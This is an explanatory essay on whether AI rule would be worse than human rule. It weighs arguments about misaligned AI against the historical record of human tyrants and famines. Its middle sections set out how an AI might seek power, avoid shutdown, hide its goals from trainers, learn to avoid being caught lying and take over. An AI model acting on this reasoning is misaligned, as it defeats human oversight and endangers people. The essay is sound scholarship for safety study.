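# Would rule by AI be worse than rule by humans? The argument from shared values and the reply from human history

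## The argument, the reply and what each would have to show

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that equals or outdoes people at most intellectual work, and some researchers fear that such systems could end up in control of the societies that built them. One reason they give is that most people care at least a little whether others live, suffer or do well, and an AI might not. On this view, such an AI would be a worse ruler than any human, since even a tyrant grew up among people and has human feelings. The usual reply is that human rulers who talked of justice and the good of their people have starved, enslaved and murdered those people in enormous numbers, so having a human in charge may never have been much of a protection.

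A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. In a takeover, a person, group or set of AI systems gains control over a society or the world that nobody else can check or reverse. It is an AI takeover if AI systems do this in pursuit of their own goals, and a human takeover if one person or a small group does it, probably with obedient AI doing much of the work. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes both from another possibility, in which nobody seizes control but the world becomes too complicated for people to steer.

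Alignment, in its narrow sense, means that an AI system tries to do what its designers or users intend. In a wider sense it means that the system's values are good by human standards. A system that faithfully carries out a warlord's orders is aligned in the narrow sense only. A misaligned AI is one whose actual guiding values differ from those its makers meant it to have. (Definitions vary. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, collects several, some of which place the fault in a system's goals and others in its behaviour.)

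### The argument

In numbered form, the case for fearing AI rule more than human rule goes like this:

1. Advanced AI systems may gain power over people.
2. Those systems may lack human values.
3. A ruler that lacks human values will treat people as obstacles to its goals, or as material for them.
4. Human rulers at least share our values.
5. So rule by AI would be worse than rule by humans.

Bales outlines why some people take premise 1 seriously, though he guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably. AI tools can help build better AI, and profits can pay for more of it, so progress may speed up. AI systems become numerous and become part of armies and economies. Some of these systems pursue goals. Money, technology and political control are useful for nearly any goal, so systems with very different goals might all try to get them. Premise 2 becomes relevant here because giving a system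 goals that reliably respect human flourishing involves unsolved technical problems.

The classic illustration of premise 3 is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, used it in a list of premises that the economist Bryan Caplan reprinted and answered in 2016. Yudkowsky wrote that the machine doesn't hate you, but "you're made out of atoms that it can use to make ...".

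Thorstad identifies a gap between premises 2 and 3. An AI that valued people's drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. To get from "lacks human values" to "treats people as material", the AI must be much more severely misaligned. It might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or it might value some other goal so highly that achieving enough of it would outweigh that harm. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky explains that he is asking only for an AI that won't kill literally everyone, not for one with exactly human values, and he thinks current techniques are not on course to deliver even that. So neither man is worried about slight misalignment, but they disagree about how likely a severe failure is.

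Premise 4 differs from the others because the best-known arguments for AI risk do not use it. A widely used version comes from Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). As Thorstad restates it, powerful AI systems that act on goals will become feasible by 2070, and people will have strong incentives to build them. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans, their power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all power, and the loss will be an existential catastrophe (extinction, or some other permanent ruin of the long-run future). None of these steps is about human rulers. Carlsmith says he does not assume that it is always good for humans to keep power; he wants to avoid disempowerment that AI systems impose on us. Yudkowsky and his co-author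 Nate Soares similarly reject the reading "AIs bad, humans good" in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page on their book's website, and say that they care about the welfare of minds in general.

Premise 4 matters once someone asks what rule by AI would be worse than, and some people hold it. In the comments under the researcher Tom Davidson's online note *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, one participant recalled that several people had considered the question years before and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation, meaning on average over the ways each might go. Refuting premise 4 would undercut that conclusion but would not affect Carlsmith's chain.

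### The reply

Human rulers have had human brains and childhoods and have professed the values that most people profess, yet many of them caused vast suffering. Either these rulers did not really share our values, in which case premise 4 is false, or they did, and the shared values gave their subjects little protection.

Caplan gave a short version of the reply in his answer to Yudkowsky. He agreed about the paperclips and that AI would not be "automatically nice", but he thought this a flimsy reason to worry, since humanity isn't automatically nice either. He wrote that Yudkowsky needed a stronger premise to reach an alarming conclusion, namely that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. Caplan found that plausible, but only because many governments would build such systems on purpose, and he found the prospect no scarier than the un-nice governments that already exist.

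Caplan was also calm because, unlike Yudkowsky, he did not expect AI to gain capability very rapidly or to pull far ahead of people. If he was right, an un-nice AI would be one more nasty power among many. Yudkowsky asked in the comments whether Caplan thought a paperclip-maker would be harmless even if it were smarter than us, or just didn't expect one to get that smart. The comparison with bad governments looks much weaker if the AI has the kind of advantage over a government that a government has over a village.

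### What "sharing our values" can mean

Much of the dispute hangs on an ambiguity in premise 4.

Take a man who finds a wallet on an empty street. He tells his children that stealing is wrong, and he believes it when he says it. That is a professed value, one that a person or an AI system states or endorses in words. He looks around, pockets the cash and drops the wallet in a bin. His operative values, the ones that actually guide what he does, including when nobody can punish him, put the cash ahead of a stranger's loss. Now suppose he learns that the money was a pensioner's rent, and remembers how angry he was when somebody kept his own lost phone. If he would then wish he had handed the wallet in, honesty is among his reflective values, those he would hold after learning more and resolving his inconsistencies. (He might instead decide that finders are keepers and forgive whoever has the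 phone. Reflection doesn't guarantee a nice answer.)

Does he share the pensioner's values? In words he does, in conduct he doesn't, and on reflection he might.

The same goes for rulers. Most of them profess much of what their subjects profess, so premise 4 is largely true of professed values, but that is almost no reassurance. Shared operative values would be very reassuring, but the reply's examples count most strongly against this version of the premise. Shared reflective values would not necessarily prevent a massacre, because a ruler could order one that they might well regret after enough honest thought.

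This is a problem for the reply as well. If the cruel rulers only professed our values, their reigns are examples of what happens under a ruler whose operative values differ from ours. Premise 3 describes the same situation with an AI as the ruler, so these examples are a reason to fear such people and equally a reason to fear such an AI. The record suggests that shared values protect us little only if rulers who did care about their subjects, at the operative level, still did terrible things, for example through false beliefs or fear of rivals. There have probably been rulers of both sorts, so anyone making the reply needs to say which sort their examples are.

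With AI systems, too, words are much easier to observe than operative values. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a model he described as far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would consider infecting every living human with tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad offers this as evidence that language models understand people too well to pursue an instruction in such a stupidly literal way. The answer is fair evidence of understanding but much weaker evidence of operative values, because the model was only answering a question and had no opportunity to infect anyone.

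### What the reply could establish

People who find the reply convincing draw at least three conclusions from it. Some infer that AI rule would be no worse than human rule. Others infer only that shared values are a weak safeguard, whoever rules. Still others infer that nobody, human or AI, should hold power that no one can check. Only the first conclusion contradicts the original argument, and it is the one that the history of human rulers supports least.

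The failures of human rulers don't by themselves show that AI is safe. In the same way, the many deaths caused each year by drivers with working brakes don't show that a car without brakes is just as safe. To find out how much brakes help, one would have to compare cars that have them with cars that don't. Historians can't make that kind of comparison for rulers, because every ruler in the historical record was human. They can establish that human values often fail to prevent atrocities, but not how many more there would have been under rulers with no human values at all.

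Humanity's record may even be a reason for more care. *Living with artificial intelligence*, by the Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold, starts from the same facts as the reply. They write that humans are "far from reliably human-friendly" and that a superintelligence that did no better than us would amplify our worst tendencies. They therefore want machines that are ethically superhuman, but they admit that people are confused about the ideals such machines should aim at and might lose some of their autonomy if machines became their moral guardians.

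The economist Robin Hanson argues that shared values are a weak safeguard. In *Prefer Law to Values* he says that if you had to leave your country for good, you would look for a place where you could prosper and where the law kept people from robbing or killing you, and would hardly choose by how the locals answer surveys about their values. Hanson thinks the same of robots, even robots vastly more capable than people, provided that the law they use to keep the peace among themselves also protects human property. In *Seek Peace, Not Values* he adds that trade, contracts and treaties have long let people live alongside strangers who think differently. A commenter on the earlier essay pointed out that such laws must include effective ways to prevent centralised power. This is a difficulty for Hanson's argument because a takeover is a case in which those measures have failed.

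Some of the most telling support for the view that nobody should hold unchecked power comes from a person who wants to stop advanced AI altogether. In the online exchange *Open letter to doomers*, a participant asked what was wrong with "rule by AGI" that wasn't also wrong with rule by parents or by the state. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can.) The letter's writer answered that humans have empathy, need each other to survive and can keep each other in check. Only empathy is a matter of values, and the writer had already conceded that people have shown they can ignore it for long periods. The other two reasons are about dependence and power. One of Caplan's readers argued similarly in 2016 that people are drawn to be nice within their groups because they depend on each other, and that a super-AI that didn't depend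 on us would be under no such pressure. On this account AI rule is still frightening, but premise 4 adds hardly anything to the case against it.

Another objection to unchecked power doesn't depend on how the ruler behaves. Bales uses "domination" to mean illegitimate power over other people, and notes that on one philosophical account, such power dominates them even while its holder isn't using it. This objection applies to both a kind superintelligence and a kind dictator.

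### Worse than which human, and worse how

It is a mistake to compare a typical example of one kind of ruler with an extreme example of the other, such as a polite chatbot with Stalin or the paperclip-maker with an elected cabinet. There are at least three comparisons to make, and the result of one doesn't settle the others.

- A typical AI system with a typical person. How today's models and ordinary people behave is relevant here.
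- An AI that seized power with a human who seized power. Neither would be typical of its kind, a point that Davidson (2025) makes central to his comparison of the two takeovers.
- An AI ruler with a government under law, which has courts, elections and officials who can refuse an order.

Bales notes that a cruel dictator losing control over a society differs from the loss of democratic control. He also counts humanity as "disenfranchised" only when humans in general lose their influence over the course of civilisation, so rule by one dictator's whims would not qualify. That definition may be too narrow, because billions of other people would have lost their influence under such a dictator.

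The right comparison depends partly on what one is trying to decide. A commenter on *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* argued that anyone choosing whether to work on alignment should compare the average world where humans control advanced AI with the average world where AI is in control. The commenter was not confident that control by, say, the United States government would turn out well. Another commenter narrowed the comparison to worlds where alignment only just succeeds and worlds where it only just fails. An AI whose alignment only just failed is more likely to have kept some human values, so the gap between these worlds is smaller.

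Whether AI rule would be worse also depends on what "worse" means. It can mean more deaths, with extinction as the limit, more suffering, or a poorer long-run future, in which people and whatever comes after them permanently lose most of the good they might have had. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which Bales quotes, covers both extinction and lasting losses of this kind.) These measures can rank the same two rulers differently. An AI that killed everyone quickly would be as bad as possible on deaths, but might cause less suffering than a sadistic dynasty that kept billions of people alive. A mild human despot whom nobody could ever remove might cause relatively few deaths and relatively little suffering, but still prevent most of the good the future could have held.

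Those who fear AI rule talk mostly about extinction and a lost future, while those who reply by citing tyrants tend to talk about suffering and mass killings that left survivors. Bales points out that many decisions now lie with people who care whether humanity survives, which he counts as a safeguard against extinction. Even a ruler who murders millions usually wants some subjects left. So shared values could be a strong safeguard against extinction even if they have done very little to prevent cruelty.

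## The case that AI would be worse because it would not share human values

The argument depends mostly on premises 2 and 3, that advanced AI systems may lack human values and that a ruler without them would treat people as obstacles or as material. People who defend these premises usually start by distinguishing intelligence from goodness. They then explain why humans still developed some goodness, why training might fail to give it to a machine, and why a machine without it would seek power.

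### Intelligence does not bring human goals with it

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the separation of intelligence from goals its standard form, which he called the orthogonality thesis. He claims that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at predicting, planning and matching means to ends. A machine could be highly intelligent in this sense and have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on one island.

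Bostrom thinks people misjudge the range of possible minds because they measure it by the people they know. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem about as different as two people can be, but their brains would look nearly identical. An intelligent alien would be stranger than either. It would probably still care about things like food, injury and its young, because evolution would have shaped it, but an AI needn't care about any of these.

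Bostrom argues that high intelligence wouldn't guarantee that a being recognised cruelty as wrong and stopped being cruel. He can appeal to David Hume, who held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire, but his argument doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if moral beliefs can motivate, a strong enough desire might override them, or a highly intelligent system might never form them. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he doesn't mind any that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner, and planning is the ability that would make an AI powerful.

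The thesis is only about what is possible. A printing press can print nearly any string of letters, but that doesn't mean most books are gibberish. Bostrom does add that a machine with a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, would probably be easier to build than one with human-like values. That was a natural view in 2012, when most people pictured programmers writing in the goal by hand. Thorstad objects that we can't simply assume future systems will need their goals in such a primitive form.

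Some critics go further and deny that intelligence can be separated from values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip stories highly unrealistic for this reason. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved to keep organisms alive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs, and values shape its intelligence from the start. This seems right about animals. But those values serve the organism's own needs and can be harmful to others, as a wolf's are to sheep. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a test of AI models that draws on science fiction plots, concludes from its data that systems approaching general intelligence naturally acquire common sense, which would make a paperclip catastrophe unlikely. That is some evidence that such a machine would not misunderstand its instructions, but much weaker evidence that a machine that understood them would not have other goals.

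### Kindness as an accident of history

If kindness doesn't come with intelligence, humans must have got it somewhere else. Yudkowsky and Soares offer an account in *Human Values Are Contingent*, another page on their book's website. They start with somebody who winces when a stranger drops a rock on his own toe. They guess that our ancestors lived by tribal politics and needed to predict who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Other brains are hard to predict, but each ancestor had a similar brain to use as a model. On this account, our ancestors evolved a simple way to predict other people, which was to pretend to be them and notice what they themselves would think. The pretence also affects the pretender's own feelings, so anyone who imagines the stranger's pain feels a little of it.

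An AI can't start from that trick. Its developers train it by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the numbers inside a network, each in the direction that improves the network's score. The network has no human body and doesn't begin with anything like a human brain, so it has to learn about people from the outside, as it might learn about the weather.

Yudkowsky and Soares give similar accounts of other things people value. They trace friendship to the need for allies and romantic love to human mating patterns, and they say that even curiosity could have taken a different form. They suggest that these feelings blurred into general goodwill because our ancestors needed to cooperate before they were clever enough to calculate the benefits. Aliens who were good at mathematics before they began to live in large groups might instead have evolved exact family instincts, caring a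 quarter as much for a cousin as for a sibling and not at all for strangers.

Human values also depend on accidents of culture. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the Christian belief that God made all human beings with helping to nearly end slavery. They would like to think that people would have reached the idea of equal moral worth in some other way, but they can't show it. In their view, raising an AI like a child wouldn't have the same effect, because culture acted on human brains and a different kind of mind would react differently to each lesson. An AI also wouldn't need our feelings to function, just as a robot arm doesn't need blood.

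Yudkowsky and Soares call the story of the wince a decent guess and admit that the truth is probably messier. If the story is exactly right, an AI can't become kind in the way that humans did. It might become kind in another way, most obviously by learning from the enormous amount of human writing used to train language models, much of which describes kindness, praises it or condemns people who lack it. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this is enough. They would sooner expect to find universal kindness in an alien society than in an AI that was trained to predict human text and solve artificial problems.

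### What training selects

Trainers can only score what a system does. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in every training situation, they earn the same score, so trainers can't use the scores to favour the goal they intended.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a clean example from a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and scores only by reaching a coin, which earns ten points. In the training levels the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent became good at getting there. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

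This is goal misgeneralisation: in new conditions, a system keeps its skills but uses them for a goal other than the one its trainers intended. The scoring rule in CoinRun was correct throughout, but running to the right was probably easier to learn, and in training it scored just as well as looking for the coin. (Badly chosen scores cause a different problem. Thorstad mentions an agent that was scored on how few dry tomatoes were in view and learned to put a bucket over its head.) In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent only for opening chests and trained it where keys were scarce. In mazes with far more keys than chests, it routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. They compare this with humans, whom evolution selected for leaving descendants but who tend to care more about food and love.

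In CoinRun the failure was easy to fix. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent pursued the coin far more reliably. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough to make the agent pursue them anywhere. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports an agent that learned the right goal by continuing to learn in the altered levels, without any information about rewards there.

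Varying the levels worked because the researchers knew which two goals they had to distinguish and could build levels where those goals led to different behaviour. To test whether an AI would take over, they would need to give it a real chance to succeed, which nobody can safely do in training. A simulated chance might work instead, unless the system can recognise the simulation. Asking the system about its goals may not help either, because, as Thorstad himself grants, a system that wanted to disempower humanity would gain little by telling us.

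But Thorstad thinks these toy agents are a poor guide. A system that has learned from text on nearly everything humans know has met a far wider range of situations, and he expects its mistakes about goals to shrink as its experience grows, much as they do in people. He also says that no known example of goal misgeneralisation is nearly severe enough to cause a catastrophe. That is true of the agents in these games, but the behaviour of today's large models is a better test of his view.

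### Knowing a value and holding it

His optimism is based partly on how well language models understand morality. For example, GPT-4o declined to give everyone tumours. The usual reply is that knowing what people value is different from valuing it. A con man who preys on widowers, for instance, takes more money the better he understands their loneliness.

The trickster shows that understanding isn't enough, but his resemblance to a language model is imperfect. In the first and longest stage of its training, a language model learns facts about people, but it also learns to produce what a person would have written next. If a system acts decently because it is copying decent people, then decency is arguably among the values that guide its behavior, at least as long as the copying lasts. Even some of the most pessimistic people in the field accept something like this about current models, including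 Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI designed on the same principles as the brain.

### Byrnes and the "ruthless sociopath"

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes predicts that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would lie, cheat and steal whenever it gained by doing so, and would not care whether anyone lived or died. He expects this "by default", meaning unless somebody invents new techniques to prevent it. This is a minority view even among people worried about AI. He describes a larger, less pessimistic group who put the chance of human extinction from AI between 5% and 50% and don't expect ruthlessness to be the normal result.

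His argument begins with ability. Suppose an AI can found an innovative company and run it for years, or invent a new field of science. It can't be doing this by acting at random, so something must explain how it finds the right actions. Byrnes thinks that only two explanations work in practice. One is imitation, in which the AI does what a skilled human would do. The other he calls consequentialism: the AI has preferences about how the future turns out and searches for actions that will satisfy them. (The word also names a theory in ethics, which is not at issue here.)

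He argues that a system that searches in this way will pursue even mild goals ruthlessly. If its goal is for a person to be happy, it will look for whatever makes that most probable, which may be drugging the person by force. If its trainers penalise lying, they can penalise only the lies they notice, so it learns to avoid getting caught.

Byrnes writes the essay as a conversation with an invented optimist, who objects that every mind anyone has met is a human or a language model, and practically none of these are ruthless sociopaths. Byrnes doesn't dispute this. He says that humans do plan for consequences, but evolution also gave them social instincts that restrain their ruthlessness, and nobody knows how to build an equivalent into an AI. Language models are mild because they get nearly all their ability from imitating people, who mostly aren't ruthless. So neither humans nor language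 models are good evidence about a system that searches for outcomes and has no social instincts.

The optimist then hopes that developers will stick to language models, but Byrnes sees two possible outcomes and expects ruthlessness in both. If language models continue to depend on imitation, he argues, they will never get far beyond what humans have already written, and some other type of AI will become the first superintelligence. If somebody does get them far beyond it, they will do so by giving the models the full power of consequentialism.

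In the discussion below the essay, he explains what "far beyond" means by imagining millions of language models in a sealed box, with a simulated world to live in, for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in roughly that position started with Stone Age knowledge and invented writing, science and industry without outside help. He argues that to match them, the models would have to keep updating themselves, and new ideas would have to be kept or dropped according to how well they served an objective. Over the centuries, he says, this selection would dilute whatever decency the models had copied from us.

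One commenter asked Byrnes why a model that imitates people well couldn't also imitate the way they invent things, social instincts included. Byrnes replied that a model can imitate a student before and after a month of studying category theory, but can't imitate the learning in between in a way that would carry over to a brand-new subject. Another commenter proposed that developers keep training a model's character throughout its learning, so that its decency is never diluted, and thought this would more likely than not produce nice AIs. This commenter added that people interpret new experiences through the values they already hold, which often strengthens those values.

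The argument is most convincing for a system built by trial and error alone to maximise a score. Developers are also building hybrids, which begin with imitation and are then trained more and more on results. For these, Byrnes has to assume that the copied character will disappear. He may be right, but reasoning alone can't settle the question. He also relies on the claim that current models owe their abilities almost entirely to imitation. One commenter already thought this less certain than before, because reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes up a growing share of the training.

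### From indifference to attack

Indifference to people doesn't by itself make a machine dangerous, since a thermostat is indifferent too. The argument that an indifferent AI would be dangerous also depends on instrumental convergence, Bostrom's name for the idea that certain intermediate goals help with nearly any final goal, so that agents with very different final goals will probably pursue them. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. For example, a machine that calculates digits of pi will calculate more of them if it has more computers, and will stop if somebody switches it off or gives it another goal. Even a modest goal may not limit the resources a machine uses. A machine meant to make thirty-two paperclips could make them and then go on using resources to check the count, provided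 that checking had no downside for it and it had no better use for the resources.

This is how people become the obstacles and material described in premise 3. Bostrom allows that the machine calculating pi might behave well as long as this was the best way to get more digits. But it would change its conduct instantly once it expected to get more digits by destroying humanity than by cooperating, so its earlier good behaviour would not guarantee good behaviour later.

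Thorstad objects that this treats several claims as one. Power may be useful for an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it. A catastrophe also requires the much stronger claim that AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

Thorstad's bank robbery is a good example, but it also helps his opponents. He says he wouldn't rob the bank because he values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An AI is supposed to lack just these kinds of human values, and without them the robbery seems much more likely. So his case is strong against anyone who infers a takeover merely from the usefulness of power, but weaker against someone who has independent grounds for thinking the AI lacks these values.

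A lack of scruples isn't enough to make an AI attempt a takeover either. The AI must care about results in the world far enough ahead for a takeover to succeed and bring those results about. An assistant whose only goal is to bring somebody coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a coup that takes a year. The AI must also value what it could gain from a takeover, after allowing for the chance of failure, more than what it could get peacefully. Some of these conditions are easy to meet, because a system that can pursue a result for months is worth a lot of money and developers are trying to build one.

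### What the theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to show mathematically that power-seeking is the normal case. The theorem that Thorstad examines most closely comes from Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). They model an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and define the agent's power in a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

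V\*(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent can collect starting from *s*. R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and the formula subtracts it because power should concern only the future. E is the average over the reward schemes the agent might have. γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1. By this definition, an agent is powerful where it could do well under many different goals.

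They then prove that if one state offers all the options another does, after relabelling, plus others, it has greater power under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. Shutdown is a state with only one option, staying off. Suppose an agent can end up switched off, in room A or in room B, and each outcome has a different reward. "Off" ranks first in only a third of the possible rankings, so in most of them the agent does better to avoid shutdown.

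Thorstad answers by changing the model. He replaces "off" with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can do things like count sheep but which it can never leave. Dreamland has more options than either room, so by the same theorem the agent would now prefer to go there under most shufflings of its goals. If real agents would do the same, providing a Dreamland would be an easy way to make them safe. If they wouldn't, because they would see that its states are much alike, then the number of states is not a good guide to their behaviour. He adds that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on shuffled versions of them, and developers don't choose those goals at random.

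The philosopher Christian Tarsney finds more truth in the idea. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he imagines an agent with randomly generated preferences that always picks the option with the best expected result. He defines power as having a larger set of outcomes, or of gambles over outcomes, to choose from. He makes "larger" precise in four ways, and on each of them the random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one. But he proves that no such ranking can cover every pair of positions. An agent satisfied by nearly any outcome will mainly want protection against a few disasters, while an agent satisfied by only a few outcomes will want better odds of getting them. An option that serves one of these purposes well may serve the other poorly.

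Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception, because no agent of this sort can do better than having it. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is useful for predicting what an AI will do if it has a good chance of gaining near-total control. It is much less useful for an AI in a world with many other agents, like the present one, where grabbing power is dangerous and means giving up other good things. He doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random.

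He also distinguishes gaining power from taking it away from others. If a group of friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's gain in power at least partly reduces another's.

### Rivals, laws and trade

An AI that did not care about people might therefore still find it best to leave them alone. Stealing is risky when others can punish it, and an AI that could make a fortune by selling its work might do better to sell it. It would also have its own reasons to support property law, since a stronger AI could otherwise rob it. It might even see a danger in taking property from humans for being obsolete, when AI models quickly become obsolete themselves.

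The standard retort is that we don't trade with ants. The reasoning, as Grace (2023) describes it in *We don't trade with ants*, is that ants have nothing we need, and if they did we could just take it. She calls this broadly wrong. One difference is that people, unlike ants, can understand offers and keep their side of a bargain.

But an AI that is able to bargain with humans may still not do so. Economists have long known that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything, but that result assumes neither can seize what the other has. If an AI could take land, minerals and power stations for less than it would cost to buy them, and human labour was worth almost nothing to it, it would have little self-interested reason to pay.

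Bostrom had partly anticipated the objection. His most alarming conclusions concern a superintelligence without serious rivals, and he wrote that other powerful agents might change the situation in ways nobody yet understood. Both sides can therefore accept that an indifferent AI becomes more dangerous as its lead over anyone who might resist it grows. They disagree about how likely a large lead is and whether having many AIs would help. AIs with different goals could hold each other in check, but they could also make a deal that left people out.

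An AI's reasons for attacking people also change as it grows stronger. While people can still switch it off, they are a real threat to it, but attacking them is risky. Once it is strong enough to be sure of winning, they are no longer much of a threat, unless they can build a second AI to oppose it. It could still have a reason to attack them, even without hating them, because they occupy land and use energy that it could put to its own purposes. By then, a small share of the world's resources would be enough to keep everybody alive and well. An AI might leave people that share if it cared about them even slightly, but otherwise it would have no reason to.

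## The case that human rulers have not shared our values in practice

Caplan told Yudkowsky that humanity isn't "automatically nice" either, though he gave no examples. He concluded that human error and passion had played such a large part in nuclear politics that a greater role for AI made him a little less worried. One of his readers went much further and wrote that a malevolent superhuman intelligence already exists, in the form of the governments, gangs and corporations that sociopaths have organised.

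Few people hold the strongest version of this view. A more moderate version is that nearly all rulers have professed ordinary human values, yet tens of millions of people died under them. These deaths are evidence against relying on shared values for protection only where the rulers really cared about their subjects, so the causes of these disasters matter as much as their size.

### The death tolls

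In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to make China an industrial power within a few years. His government merged farms into communes, banned private grain storage and sent millions of peasants to make iron and steel. The famine that followed killed more people than any other in history. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) reports published estimates of 16.5 to 45 million dead in just over three years, most of them in the countryside.

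The top figure comes from the historian Frank Dikötter. *Great Leap into Famine*, a critical review of his book by the economic historian Ó Gráda (2011), reports that demographers had previously proposed between 18 and 32.5 million deaths. Dikötter raised the highest of these estimates by about half because archival reports did not match the published local records. A London Review of Books review of *Tombstone*, another history of the famine, calls his result about 10 million higher than most experts' estimates but not preposterous.

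Estimates of the death toll depend heavily on how many people would have died in those years without a famine, because the archives don't separate ordinary deaths from the rest. Dikötter assumes a normal death rate of 10 per 1,000 people a year. Ó Gráda finds this implausibly low, since less than a decade earlier the rate had probably been about 25 per 1,000. China had roughly 650 million people, so assuming a normal rate of 15 instead of 10 lowers a four-year total by about 13 million deaths.

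Missing births can also be confused with deaths. China had about 52 million fewer people in 1962 than its earlier growth would have produced, but the Cato Institute's *There's a mystery in China that's decades old* warns against calling this a death toll, because the figure includes babies who were never born. The journalist Yang Jisheng, who wrote *Tombstone*, estimates the two separately, at 36 million deaths and another 40 million births that never happened, according to the History News Network.

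The Soviet famine of 1932 and 1933 also followed a drive to force peasants into collective farms and take their grain. Meng and colleagues cite an estimate by the historians Davies and Wheatcroft that up to 6.5 million people died across the Soviet Union. About 3.9 million of Ukraine's 31 million people died, or one in eight, according to Merchants and Mechanics' *The Holodomor and Mao's Famine* (2017), which draws on Anne Applebaum's history of the famine. Historians argue less about these numbers than about whether Stalin meant to destroy the Ukrainians as a nation. But in January 1933 his government barred starving peasants from leaving Ukraine to look for food, so by then it must have known about the starvation.

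King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State as his private possession from 1885 to 1908. The death toll is very uncertain, with estimates from about 1.5 million to 15 million. There was no census when Leopold took over, so historians have to guess how many people lived there. They also have to decide how many deaths from sleeping sickness and other epidemics to blame on a regime that had left people hungry and on the run.

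The figures for the Holocaust are much firmer, because researchers can compare censuses from before and after the war, and because the killers kept transport lists and reported numbers to their superiors. Nazi Germany murdered between five and six million Jews. The historian Raul Hilberg estimated 5.1 million, and most other estimates are closer to six million. The regime also killed millions of other people, including about three million captured Soviet soldiers, many of whom it left to starve.

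### Rummel's totals

The political scientist R. J. Rummel used the word "democide" for murder by governments. It covers massacres, deadly labour camps and famines that a government knowingly causes, but not the deaths of soldiers in battle. In *Death by Government* (1994), he estimated that democide killed about 169 million people from 1900 to 1987, several times the number who died fighting in wars. He concluded that the more power a government has, the more people it kills.

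Rummel later raised the twentieth-century total to about 262 million, mostly because of two changes. He added about 50 million deaths for European colonial rule after reading about Leopold's Congo. He had also left out the Chinese famine, which he had taken for a blunder, until a biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday convinced him that Mao knew what was happening. That judgement added 38 million deaths, about a seventh of the new total. Ó Gráda calls the biography controversial and thinks that China's leaders learned only late how bad the famine was.

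Critics also object to Rummel's method. He mostly collected other people's estimates and chose a number between the lowest and the highest, so if the published estimates tend to be too high, his will be too. In *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, Tomislav Dulić (2004) checked Rummel's figures for Yugoslavia and found them badly inflated, partly because Rummel had relied on unreliable sources. Rummel's Soviet total of nearly 62 million also looks too high. The archives that opened after the Soviet collapse record about 800,000 executions between 1921 and 1953. Deaths in camps, deportations and famines add many millions, but few specialists now give a total close to his.

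Half of Rummel's original total would still be more than 80 million dead, so human rulers have been extremely dangerous even if his estimate is twice the true figure. Explaining why is harder. There are at least four explanations, which often apply to the same ruler.

### Who wants to rule

The people who get power may not be typical. Psychologists call three overlapping traits the "dark triad": narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance), Machiavellianism (manipulating others for gain) and psychopathy (callousness and lack of guilt, often with recklessness). Althaus and Baumann add sadism to the list in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020). They argue that people with high levels of these traits may be more eager for power and sometimes better at getting it, especially where there is no rule of law. If people rise by betraying and murdering their colleagues,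 anyone reluctant to do that will probably lose.

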